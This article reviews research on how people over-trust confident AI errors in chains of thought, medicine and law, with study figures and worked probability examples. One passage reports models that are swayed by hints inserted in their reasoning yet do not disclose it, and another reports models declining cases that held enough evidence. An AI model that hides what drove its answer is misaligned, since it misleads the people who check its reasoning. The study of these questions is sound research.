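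Participants with AI got fewer questions right than those without it, so the advice must have replaced some answers that people would have got right alone. When money was at stake, they consulted the AI slightly less, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and did somewhat better. They still lost about 36 cents each over the six questions under the payment rule, compared with 3 cents for those without AI. The results were similar when the advice appeared automatically. Professionals have much more at stake than 10 cents, but lawyers have still filed invented citations without checking them.

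In another of the experiments, 812 people rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Without AI or money at stake, their average confidence was 30, close to the 28% of questions they got right. With AI, their average confidence was 76, but they got 10% right. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found a similar effect on a task with no wrong answers built in. When 300 people planned events, those who received AI advice became more confident in both the AI and themselves.

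### Finding errors in a chain of thought

Showing the chain of thought might help readers find the step that went wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that research on explanations in general has had conflicting results. Explanations sometimes help people use AI advice more appropriately and sometimes make them rely on it too much.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) report the most encouraging result in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* They planted single errors in GPT-5's solutions to short problems and asked 50 people recruited in university classes to find them. When the solution was a plain series of steps, participants identified the wrong step 95.5% of the time and saw an error in only 7.7% of the sound solutions. When the solution began with a plan, they identified the wrong step 57.1% of the time and saw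 an error in 19.2% of the sound solutions, yet this format got the most votes for overall favorite (26%).

The numbers are small (21 out of 22 would give 95.5%), and the task was easy. Participants were asked to look for an error, and the solutions averaged fewer than four steps, compared with an average of 370 lines for Qwen3's chains on competition mathematics.

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 800 people could spot errors in a model's reasoning. Each participant read one chain of thought about whether the behavior in a picture and its caption was morally acceptable. Participants noticed 69% of contradictions and 66% of invented details, but only 39% of omissions, in which the chain skipped a necessary premise. They also flagged 15.5% of the chains that had no error. Those who missed an error rated their agreement with the model's verdict at 4.08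 on a seven-point scale, close to the 4.21 among readers of error-free chains.

Omissions were also the most common error in chains of thought that six models wrote unaided. If a chain of thought about a drug dose leaves out the patient's kidney function, every sentence in it may still be true, so a reader has to know what should be there to notice the error.

### Better judgment or just more trust?

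Finding a planted error is different from deciding whether to accept an answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 high school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, together with DeepSeek R1's answers. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. Each of the five groups of 25 saw something different beside the answer.

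| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the chain | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the paper's table, people who saw the chain of thought accepted more right answers but did not accept more wrong ones. This doesn't support the abstract's conclusion that chains of thought raise acceptance whether or not the answer is right. That description fits the one-sided argument better, because it raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

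People accepted about seven more of every hundred right answers, and about seven more of every hundred wrong ones, when they saw the reasoning chain than when they saw the two-sided arguments. The two-sided arguments are therefore better when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than accepting a right one does good. But each acceptance rate is based on only about 100 judgments, so a seven-point difference could easily be due to chance.

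Participants' opinions of the chain of thought were a poor guide to whether an answer was right. When they found the chain helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, although only about half of all the answers were right. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged more accurately. Highlighting parts of a chain helps users recognize right answers but can also make wrong ones persuasive, according to the survey of earlier work in *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026).

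### Whether the displayed reasoning produced the answer

A reader who checks a chain of thought assumes that the answer depends on it, which is partly true. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted hints into the chains of thought of three reasoning models, across 45,000 samples. The hints reliably changed the models' answers, but the models systematically did not disclose that influence. A chain of thought can therefore affect an answer without fully showing where the answer came from.

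A chain of reasoning can also help a model without being a valid argument. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), very small models learned to solve school mathematics problems from chains that a program could check. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the right answers came with an invalid chain. Other models, which learned from chains swapped between unrelated problems, never wrote a valid chain but still answered 82% of familiar kinds of problem correctly. These rates aren't evidence about current commercial models, but they show that a flaw in the reasoning doesn't prove the answer wrong.

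*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers can tell which steps in a model's reasoning affect later ones. The researchers deleted sentences one at a time from reasoning texts by DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 and had the model rewrite the next part. They then asked 80 people which of four earlier sentences would change a later one if deleted. People chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

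The result shows that readers can't predict a model's next sentence, but it doesn't show that they misunderstand how the model reached its answer. In one question, the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters", and the right choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step". Deleting that remark changed what the model wrote next, but probably not how it worked out the distance.

Most users of commercial models see a summary instead of the chain. Readers find summaries easier to follow than R1's raw chains, according to *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025). But readability is not evidence that a text shows how the model reached its answer. In Palod and colleagues' study, the one-sided argument was the explanation participants most often called helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, even though a different model, DeepSeek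 V3, had written it afterwards.

### Warnings and expressed doubt

If readers can't find the error themselves, the system could show them where its answer is uncertain. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 people and eight hard medical questions, four of which the AI had answered wrongly. One group saw a single uncertainty figure for the whole answer, another saw one for each step of the argument, a third saw uncertain words shaded red, and a fourth saw no uncertainty information.

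None of the uncertainty displays reliably improved people's accuracy. Shading the words made people agree with the AI more often. The other two displays made people less confident in their own answers but did not increase agreement. People who saw a figure for each step checked the web less, apparently because they relied on the figures instead. The figures came from GPT-4o mini, and the researchers deliberately did not select questions on which its uncertainty was accurate. Displaying a model's uncertainty cannot help a reader catch an error that the model gives with high confidence.

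Expressing uncertainty in words may work better than giving figures. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. A study led by UC Irvine cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers found that people generally overestimate how accurate language models are, but that phrases matching the model's uncertainty helped them tell right answers from wrong ones (UC Irvine, 2025).

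Park and colleagues varied the tone of their chains and report that readers detected errors in 50.4% of cases when the tone was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. These figures seem to count false alarms as detections, because their average of about 46% is closer to the share of all chains that readers flagged, including flawless ones (48%), than to the average share of faulty chains they flagged (about 58%). A confident tone made readers less likely to flag an error, real or not, but it is less certain how much of the drop was in real errors.

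Metzger and colleagues (cited by Villavicencio and colleagues) found that disclaimers about a model's limitations can reduce excessive trust. But every major chatbot already carries a notice that it can make mistakes, and users often accept wrong answers anyway. Because the same notice applies to every answer, it doesn't help users tell which ones need checking.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

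Another approach is to have reviewers commit to their own answer first. Buçinca and colleagues, cited by Lim and colleagues, reported in 2021 that making people think before they accept advice can reduce over-reliance on it. Two other experiments show that this approach has limits.

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had 752 people act as hiring managers. For each candidate, they made a decision, saw an AI's recommendation, and decided again. In the second half, they also received a rating of the candidate's personality, the factor that counted most. The researchers told them the AI didn't have this rating.

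People who saw only the AI's recommendation agreed with it on 77.3% of these candidates, while those who also saw its reasoning at length agreed on 81.7%. The personality rating raised accuracy by 18.2 points in the first group and 15.0 in the second, so seeing the reasoning reduced how much people benefited from information only they had. A short version of the reasoning had nearly the same effect as the long one. Everyone made their own decision before seeing the recommendation, so the experiment can't show how much worse they would have done without that step.

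In *Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023), 118 students answered multiple-choice questions, then saw advice and could revise their answers. Whether the advice was correct made no significant difference to how much weight they gave it, even though they had their own answers to compare it with.

### When one answer in a hundred is wrong

In most of these experiments, at least half of the AI's answers were wrong. But when a model is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who checks 100 answers a week has a 37% chance of having no errors to find that week ($0.99^{100}$). Research on older kinds of automation suggests that reviewers then pay less attention. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which describes people scrutinizing automated aids less as they come to trust them.

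Review would weaken even if attention never slipped, because a reviewer's suspicions, like a filter's flags, are less often right when errors are rare. If a share $e$ of answers is wrong, and the reviewer suspects a share $s$ of the wrong ones and $f$ of the right ones, the chance that a suspicion is right is

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{suspicious}) = \frac{es}{es + (1-e)f}$$

Park and colleagues' readers flagged 39.4% of chains with omissions ($s$) and 15.5% of flawless chains ($f$). At those rates, if half of all answers are wrong, a flagged answer is wrong 72% of the time. If one in a hundred is wrong, a flagged answer is wrong 2.5% of the time. It still has a 97.5% chance of being right, so by the $c/(1+c)$ rule it is worth using unless a wrong answer does more than 39 times as much harm as a right one does good. A reviewer who ignores a suspicion in that case is nearly always right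 to do so, and learns to ignore later ones.

Reviewers can also change right answers to wrong ones, as models do when they check their own steps. At this error rate, doing so to 1% of the right answers would cancel the gain from fixing every error.

The errors that remain are probably harder to spot. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried their six film questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the models often got five right, but all three failed on the sixth. It asked about the vehicle a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, a lesser-known film that few users could check from memory. People judge answers much more accurately when they know the subject. In Palod and colleagues' study, participants who saw no explanation judged 80% of the AI's answers correctly when they said they knew the solution, and 47% when they said they couldn't solve the problem.

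A more accurate model can make users much safer even when they review its answers less carefully, at least if they don't respond by using it for riskier work. If 10% of answers are wrong and a reviewer catches half of the errors, wrong answers that get through make up 5% of the total. If a better model is wrong 1% of the time and the reviewer catches only one error in five, that figure falls to 0.8%. Motivation also helps, as the 10-cent payments showed. None of these experiments varied how often the AI was wrong, so the claim that people grow careless with accurate language models still rests mainly on research into other machines. Palod and colleagues deliberately avoided a near-perfect AI, because people who trusted every answer would then have looked like good judges.

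A person and a model can also do better together than either alone. In the same study, half of R1's answers were right, compared with 59% of those that participants accepted after reading arguments for and against. The gain is modest. The participants had little means of checking the answers and probably couldn't have solved most of the problems themselves. Fok and Weld (2024), whom Lim and colleagues cite, argue that explanations help only when users can verify the answer. Chen and colleagues' hiring task suggests that working together can also help when the person knows something important that the model doesn't, although seeing the model's reasoning partly undid this benefit. Trials with clinicians test both conditions in real work.

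An organization can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by adding known wrong answers to their queue, much as these researchers did. With five planted errors for every 100 real answers, about 13% of reviewers' suspicions would be right, instead of 2.5%. Reviewers who can't tell planted errors from real ones would have more reason to follow up each suspicion.

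## How are confident errors caught in medicine?

A model's wrong answer has to get past several checks before it harms a patient. The model may decline to answer, or software may withhold the answer. If neither happens, a clinician may disagree, a test may contradict the diagnosis, or a pharmacist may query the prescription. If all of these fail, the patient may come back because the treatment isn't working. A confident error is most likely to get past the first two checks, because they depend on the model showing some doubt.

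### Radiologists against 16 models

RadLE 2.0, short for Radiology's Last Exam, tests whether models leave a diagnosis to a human when they should. The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India gave 200 cases to 16 models and a panel of radiologists, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. The models rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4 and could also answer "I don't know", which scored zero. A high-confidence answer earned full points if it was right and lost the same number if it was wrong. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

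When the models are ranked by accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro comes first instead, almost level with the radiologists. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 leads a third ranking, which combines how reliable a model's own answers are, how many cases it handles alone and how well it passes on the rest.

Two readers with the same accuracy can get very different scores. Suppose each diagnoses 110 of the 200 cases correctly, gaining ten points for each correct answer and losing ten for each wrong one. One answers every case with full confidence and scores 200. The other says "I don't know" to 60 of the 90 cases it would have got wrong, and scores 800. The lab found that several models would have scored much better if they had declined more often. Open-weight models and those trained specifically for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong.

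The score isn't a measure of calibration, though. If the points at stake rise with stated confidence and a wrong answer always loses what a right one would earn, then staking $s$ points on an answer with a chance $q$ of being right earns on average

$$sq - s(1-q) = s(2q-1)$$

Whenever $q$ is above 50%, the expected score is highest at the highest stake, so a reader who is 60% sure does best by claiming full confidence. The score mainly measures how well a reader separates answers that are probably right from those that are probably wrong. A larger penalty would suit a hospital better and could change the models' ranking again.

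The radiologists themselves earned just under half the available points. Doctors can also be confidently wrong. *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success* (Guetta, 2026) reports on a study by the University of Haifa, the Technion and Rambam hospital in Israel, in which professionals diagnosed difficult X-rays correctly about 37% of the time while their confidence stayed around 80%.

Models are catching up quickly on accuracy. On the lab's first test, which had 50 hard cases, radiologists got 83% right and trainees 45%, while the best model in September 2025, GPT-5, got 30%. Two months later, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Gemini scored 51% in its web version and 57% with its thinking set to high. The 57% is an average of three runs that ranged from 52% to 60%, so the six-point difference is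 weak evidence that the extra thinking helped.

### Diagnosing before the facts are in

On a ward, facts arrive over hours or days, not all at once like the images in a radiology quiz. For *Ask Before You Diagnose*, Presacan, Grama and colleagues (2026) built a test called Safe-Psych using 1,048 notes from a Romanian psychiatric hospital. They split each note into up to five parts, from the first symptoms to the psychological examination. Two psychiatrists marked the earliest part at which a diagnosis was justified, and a third settled their disagreements. In about 9% of cases, even the full note did not justify a diagnosis.

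The researchers gave nine models the full notes and told them to diagnose only if they had enough evidence. Most still diagnosed more than 60% of the cases that lacked enough information, and Gemma-3-27B diagnosed over 90% of them. Mistral-3.1-24B was more cautious, but it also declined nearly 60% of the cases that did contain enough. Among 1,000 such notes, 90 of which lack enough information, a model that wrongly diagnoses 60% of the insufficient cases makes 54 unfounded diagnoses. One that declines 60% of the sufficient cases leaves 546 patients without a diagnosis that their notes support. A clinic where a psychiatrist sees every patient anyway could tolerate the second kind of error more easily.

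The models could also have asked for more information. When the prompt showed only the first part of the note and asked for a diagnosis, Claude Opus 4.6 asked for more in over half of the cases where it should have, GPT-5.4 in about a quarter, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in fewer than 10%. Early diagnoses were less accurate than those made once the evidence was sufficient. Telling the models they could ask or decline reduced early diagnoses, but they then failed to make many diagnoses that they should have made.

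With larger thinking budgets, Gemini 2.5 Flash named the right category of illness more often, but it did not steadily improve at recognizing insufficient notes and still declined to answer from too many sufficient ones. This fits Kirichenko and colleagues' AbstentionBench results, in which models were worse at declining to answer on a set of medical questions than on any other set.

The figures for insufficient cases are less certain than the rest because there were fewer than 100 such cases, all from a single hospital. The notes had also lost details in anonymization and been machine-translated. In about one case in ten, the two psychiatrists disagreed on whether the information was sufficient, so some of the models' "unfounded" diagnoses may be ones a competent psychiatrist would have made.

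*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, a study by McCoy and colleagues, uses script concordance testing, a method from medical education, to examine how models revise a diagnosis. Each question describes a patient and a working diagnosis, then adds a new fact, according to The Gateway, a student newspaper at the University of Alberta. The test-taker judges whether the fact makes the diagnosis more likely, less likely or neither. For example, if a doctor suspects a blood clot in the lung, a recent long flight makes it more likely, but a childhood appendix operation makes no difference.

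On 750 such questions, models did better than medical students but worse than resident and senior physicians. Pittman reports in *Teaching AI to Think Like a Clinician* that the models struggled to recognize when a new fact should change nothing, and that they chose extreme answers too often. Gema and colleagues found that longer thinking similarly led Claude Opus 4 to give more weight to students' sleep and stress, which barely predicted their grades. A model that treats every detail as evidence can become more certain just because the patient's file is longer.

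The method measures agreement with a panel of experts, who tend to avoid extreme answers. A model can therefore lose points for answering "much more likely" where the panel chose "more likely", even though its answer may be right. But treating an irrelevant fact as relevant is an error on any scale.

### Where reasoning and confidence do help

Other studies are more favourable to reasoning. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) tested 11 models on seven kinds of medical task. It counted as hallucinations any false, illogical or unsupported statements that could alter a clinical decision. Step-by-step reasoning significantly reduced these in 86.4% of comparisons, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 87.6% to more than 97%. Doctors who examined the remaining errors attributed 64–72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events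 rather than to missing knowledge. That helps explain the large gain, since reasoning can correct a mistaken sequence of events.

*Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) seems to contradict this. In its tests, models that reason at length hallucinated in 68.7% of cases and other models in 64.7%. But the first study changed the prompt and kept the model the same, while the second compared models that also differ in size, age and training, so a gap of four points is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning. The second study does give a plausible way for reasoning to cause harm, since a chain of thought can carry an early false premise through to the conclusion.

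Reasoning models also do well on many ordinary medical tasks. *Reasoning‐optimised large language models reach near‐expert accuracy on board‐style orthopaedic exams* reports that OpenAI's o3 answered 93.6% of 702 questions correctly, compared with 69.7% for the older GPT-4. In Sohn Lab's *Demonstrating the Reliability of Reasoning-Capable Large Language Models in Radiologic Numerical Tasks*, GPT-5 mini was at least 99% accurate at extracting and judging numbers in radiology reports. In a *Science* study summarized by the medical reference service epocrates, o1 outperformed physicians on a range of difficult diagnostic tasks. On 143 published case conferences, o1 listed the right diagnosis 78.3% of the time but put it first only 52% of the time, so a doctor who read only the first diagnosis would lose much of the benefit.

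*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) provides the best evidence that a model's confidence in its medical answers is informative. Nazzal wrote 45 fictional cases in which a patient's failing memory could come from Alzheimer's disease or from depression. The cases varied in how strongly the evidence favoured one diagnosis and in whether any of it was missing or contradictory. Nazzal gave each case to GPT-4.1 nano, a small non-reasoning model, with three differently worded prompts.

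The model was right 93.5% of the time, but its stated confidence averaged 78.4%, so it was underconfident overall. Its confidence rose with the strength of the evidence and fell by about five points when information was missing. Its confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones well (AUROC 0.876), although that figure is based on only seven errors.

Contradictory evidence did not lower the model's confidence. When the evidence moderately favoured Alzheimer's but the patient also had signs of depression, the model was right in four of nine answers and stated an average confidence of 73%. Those nine answers came from three cases, so the 44% accuracy is very uncertain. But the pattern matters because older patients often have several illnesses at once. A filter that relies on stated confidence would flag an incomplete record more readily than a contradictory one.

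In the same test, GPT-5.5 got every case right, with an average confidence of 79%. Nazzal's cases were too easy to show whether the model is less confident when it is wrong.

### Handing the case on

A model must recognize that the evidence is inconclusive before it can hand a case on. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* tested this by asking models whether the notes in published case reports met the criteria for a diagnosis. Five large commercial models, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, were right 45–65% of the time. ConfiDx, a 70-billion-parameter model trained for this task, was right 80–90% of the time, so training can improve this ability considerably.

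Older image-reading software can also leave uncertain cases to a doctor. *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors* (Yesil, 2026) describes a system that assesses each possible finding separately, so it can report a clear fracture and leave a doubtful shadow on the same X-ray to the radiologist. This cut classification errors by up to a third. That figure counts only the software's errors, not those the radiologist will make in reading some of the doubtful shadows.

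Hospitals should also check what kind of patients a published figure comes from. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, December 2026) reports on mammography software that shows the radiologist how reliable its reading is. The software detected 93% of cancers (its sensitivity), and 94.6% of its all-clears were right (its negative predictive value). But fewer than one in a hundred women at a routine screening have breast cancer, so if software cleared everyone, more than 99% of its all-clears would be right. The 94.6% therefore presumably comes from a group with a much higher cancer rate, and a clinic can't apply it to routine screening.

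### Confidence filters on medical images

Even when a model answers, a filter can withhold the answer if confidence is low. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared several confidence signals on 94 multiple-choice cases from the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine. Each model answered every case 20 times and stated its confidence each time. The combined signal multiplies how often an answer came up by the average confidence stated with it.

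| AUROC (0.5 is chance) | First answer right | Stated confidence, first answer | Agreement over 20 answers | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74% | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 49% | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, but its stated confidence was hardly better than chance at identifying its wrong answers. Repeating the question identified them much better. For Claude, a single confidence figure worked at least as well as 20 answers. With only 94 cases, each AUROC has a margin of error of about ±0.1, so only Gemini's improvement is clearly larger than chance would explain. A hospital therefore has to test these signals on the model it uses.

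An average AUROC treats all errors alike, although some do far more harm than others. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 open models on 200 written radiology questions, for which a radiologist had marked the wrong options that could lead to serious harm, delay or mismanagement. A harmful answer counted as "dangerously overconfident" if the model's repeated answers had a consistency score of at least 0.80, which means roughly that at least 19 of 20 answers agreed.

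| Average of 34 models | Right | Harmful errors | Harmful errors with high consistency | Share of harmful errors a filter would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% | 67% |
| One search of a radiology reference site | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% | 59% |
| Several searches, with a written report | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% | 78% |
| Explanation written by a clinician | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 62% |

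If a hospital released only highly consistent answers, more than half of the harmful errors would get through in all four conditions (last column, calculated from the published averages). Searching several times produced more right answers than searching once, but also more harmful errors that models repeated consistently, possibly because a finished report makes a single conclusion look settled, as a long chain of thought does. The clinicians who wrote the explanations in the last row knew the right answers, so a real search tool is unlikely to match that result.

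The harmful errors were concentrated in a few questions. On each of the 15 worst questions, between 18 and 33 of the 34 models chose a harmful option. Those 15 account for at least a third of all the harmful errors made without evidence. A second model would often have made the same mistake, and majority votes among three models did not reduce harmful errors. A hospital could instead collect such questions as it discovers them and send similar cases directly to a specialist.

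Filters can also work on parts of an answer. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* describes ConRad, a method that trains a model to state its confidence in a whole radiology report or in each sentence. A radiologist can then concentrate on the sentences with low confidence. The method can't flag a finding that the report leaves out, because there is no sentence to label.

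### Tests, pharmacists and second readers

Medicine has an advantage over many other fields because a blood test or a scan can provide evidence that doesn't depend on the model's reasoning. Suppose a model diagnoses an infection in 1,000 patients, states 95% confidence each time and is right for 800 of them. If a laboratory test detects 90% of infections and gives a false positive in 10% of people without one, it will be positive for 720 of the infected patients and 20 of the others. The model's diagnosis is wrong for 20% of all the patients, but for only 2.7% of those who test positive.

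But a doctor who believes the model's 95% may misread a negative result. If the chance of infection before the test is $p$, the chance after a negative result is

$$\frac{0.1\,p}{0.1\,p + 0.9\,(1-p)}$$

With $p$ at 95%, this comes to 68%, so the doctor would probably treat the patient anyway. With $p$ at the true 80%, it is 31%, and the doctor would have good reason to look for another cause. An overconfident diagnosis can therefore make the test less likely to lead the doctor to the error.

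A test also helps only if someone orders it. If the model confidently diagnoses a patient's chest pain as muscular, the doctor may see no reason to check the heart. Psychiatry has few direct tests, which is one reason Presacan and colleagues chose it for their study.

A pharmacist is well placed to catch a dose ten times too high or a dangerous combination of drugs, because those errors are visible in the prescription and the patient's medication record. A correct dose of a drug for the wrong disease looks like any other prescription, so a pharmacist who doesn't know the patient's symptoms has little chance of noticing the mistake.

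The second reader can also be the AI. *AI Spotters Catch Radiology Text Errors in Seconds* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a general-purpose model found more of the internal errors in radiology reports than radiologists did, and worked almost ten times faster. Such an error might be mentioning the left kidney in one place and the right in another. Because the doctor reaches a conclusion first, a confident model has less influence on it.

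A 2025 study by Robert Korom and colleagues, with OpenAI, is the largest trial of this arrangement with a language model. It covered 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool based on GPT-4o that read their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Follow-up calls to patients showed no clear difference in how many recovered, perhaps because most had minor illnesses that would have passed anyway.

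AI can also draft a report for a doctor to correct. *AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors* (Yesil, 2026) describes an evaluation of Aidoc's First Read on more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray images, in which radiologists made significantly fewer major errors when the software helped draft their reports. A lower total can still include errors that the drafts introduced. A hospital would need to count those separately to decide how carefully to check the drafts.

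Follow-up is the last chance to catch an error in treatment, and it often comes too late to prevent harm. It can still reveal confident errors that no one suspected, which helps measure how well the other checks work. To find these errors, the clinic has to record what the model advised and compare it with what turned out to be wrong with the patient, even when the patient seemed to need no further care.

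### Doctors who received wrong advice

Experiments with deliberately wrong advice show how often clinicians resist it. In a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25%, and even the most experienced only 45%.

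Also in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians catch an AI model's errors. They gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure, each with a chest X-ray. Without AI, the clinicians made the right diagnosis 73% of the time. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3. When the biased model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray it had relied on, accuracy fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two declines was small enough to be due to chance. Some of the highlighted areas were clearly irrelevant to the diagnosis, so the clinicians had a visible sign that the model was unreliable.

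Unlike the previous two experiments, a 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues used a language model. It involved 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course in using AI. Every doctor could consult ChatGPT's advice on six cases, but for half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained planted errors. Those doctors scored an average of 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. Training in AI therefore didn't prevent the errors from affecting their reasoning, although the trial had no untrained group to show whether it reduced the effect.

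Like Marcoccia and colleagues' film questions, all three experiments contained far more wrong advice than a good current model would give. The doctors tested also still had their own skills to rely on. In a 2025 Polish study that The Decoder describes, doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies found fewer precancerous lesions when they worked without it. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so something else may have changed over the same period, but a doctor who has lost some skill will be worse at catching the model's errors.

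### Errors that coincide

Multiplying a model's error rate by the share of errors a doctor misses assumes that the doctor is as good at catching errors in the cases the model gets wrong as in other cases. On that assumption, if a model is wrong in 6.8% of cases and a doctor misses 26% of errors, 1.8% of patients should end up with a wrong diagnosis.

Suppose instead that one case in ten is hard. On hard cases, the model is wrong half the time and the doctor misses 80% of its errors. On the easy ones, the model is wrong 2% of the time and the doctor misses 20%. The averages are still 6.8% and 26%, but the share of patients with a wrong diagnosis is now

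$$0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.02 \times 0.2 = 0.0436$$

or 4.4%, more than twice as many. The harmful errors that Wind and colleagues found on a few questions, and the Israeli professionals' confidence on difficult X-rays, suggest that this second picture is closer to the truth.

A doctor's mistake in the prompt can also carry over into the model's answer. *Multi model assurance analysis* gave six models 300 fictional cases, each with one invented laboratory test, physical sign or disease. The models routinely explained the invented detail as though it were real, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation*. A one-line warning that the information might be inaccurate reduced these errors significantly. A doctor who types in the wrong test result may take the model's confident explanation of it as confirmation. The doctor can get a more independent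 opinion by giving the model the original findings without the suspected diagnosis.

### What regulators require

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, a US law, exempts software that supports clinical decisions from regulation as a medical device only if health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations rather than rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images isn't exempt, so a product that reads X-rays counts as a device even if it clearly shows the basis for its results. In 2022 guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned that people are more likely to over-rely on software when a decision is urgent, because they have no time to review its recommendations.

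A reasoning model makes this condition harder to apply, because its chain of thought looks like the basis for a recommendation but may not be. A link to the relevant guideline and the patient's test results gives the doctor a way to check the recommendation without relying on the chain of thought.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, addresses over-reliance more directly. People who oversee high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and override it. The system's design must also help them stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much. The trial with doctors in Pakistan who had been trained to use AI suggests that awareness may not be enough. A stricter rule could require developers to show how many planted errors clinicians catch when using the product.

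These rules assume that a clinician will check the model's answer. The Decoder reports that more and more people upload their own X-rays and MRI scans to chatbots. Unless they also see a doctor, the only remaining checks are whether the model declines to interpret the scan and whether their health improves.

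## How are confident errors caught in law?

A lawyer who doubts a model's account of a case can look the case up, because courts publish many of their decisions. A brief, the written argument a party files with a court, names the decisions it relies on, so readers know where to start checking. Few medical diagnoses come with a similar list of sources. But a citation can be wrong in several ways, and a check that finds one kind of error may miss another.

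### Fabricated, misstated and outdated cases

A fabricated case is the easiest error to catch. Anyone can type the citation into CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions, and see whether it leads to the case the brief names. In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up.

A misstated case is a real case that doesn't support the point it is cited for. Looking it up confirms that it exists, which could make a hurried lawyer trust the claim more. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that the case also passes a search in KeyCite, a citator (a service that tracks how later courts have treated a decision). To find the error, someone has to read the opinion and compare it with the claim.

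Even a careful reading of a case can miss that the law is outdated. The case exists and supports the claim, but a later court has overturned it or a legislature has changed the statute. Citators are designed to find this error. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that commercial citators come with paid subscriptions. Free Law Project, the non-profit behind CourtListener, is still building a free one.

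These checks work just as well on claims that sound certain, because none of them uses the model's confidence, but someone has to carry them out.

### When the right case is missing

Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested whether models admit it when they can't find a suitable case. US judges often follow a citation with a short summary of the cited case's holding, which is the court's decision on a point of law. Each question in CaseHOLD, an existing test, shows a passage from an opinion with this summary removed and offers five holdings to fill the gap. One is the original, and the other four are similarly worded holdings from other cases. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", to all 5,314 test questions and, in 1,670 of them, replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case.

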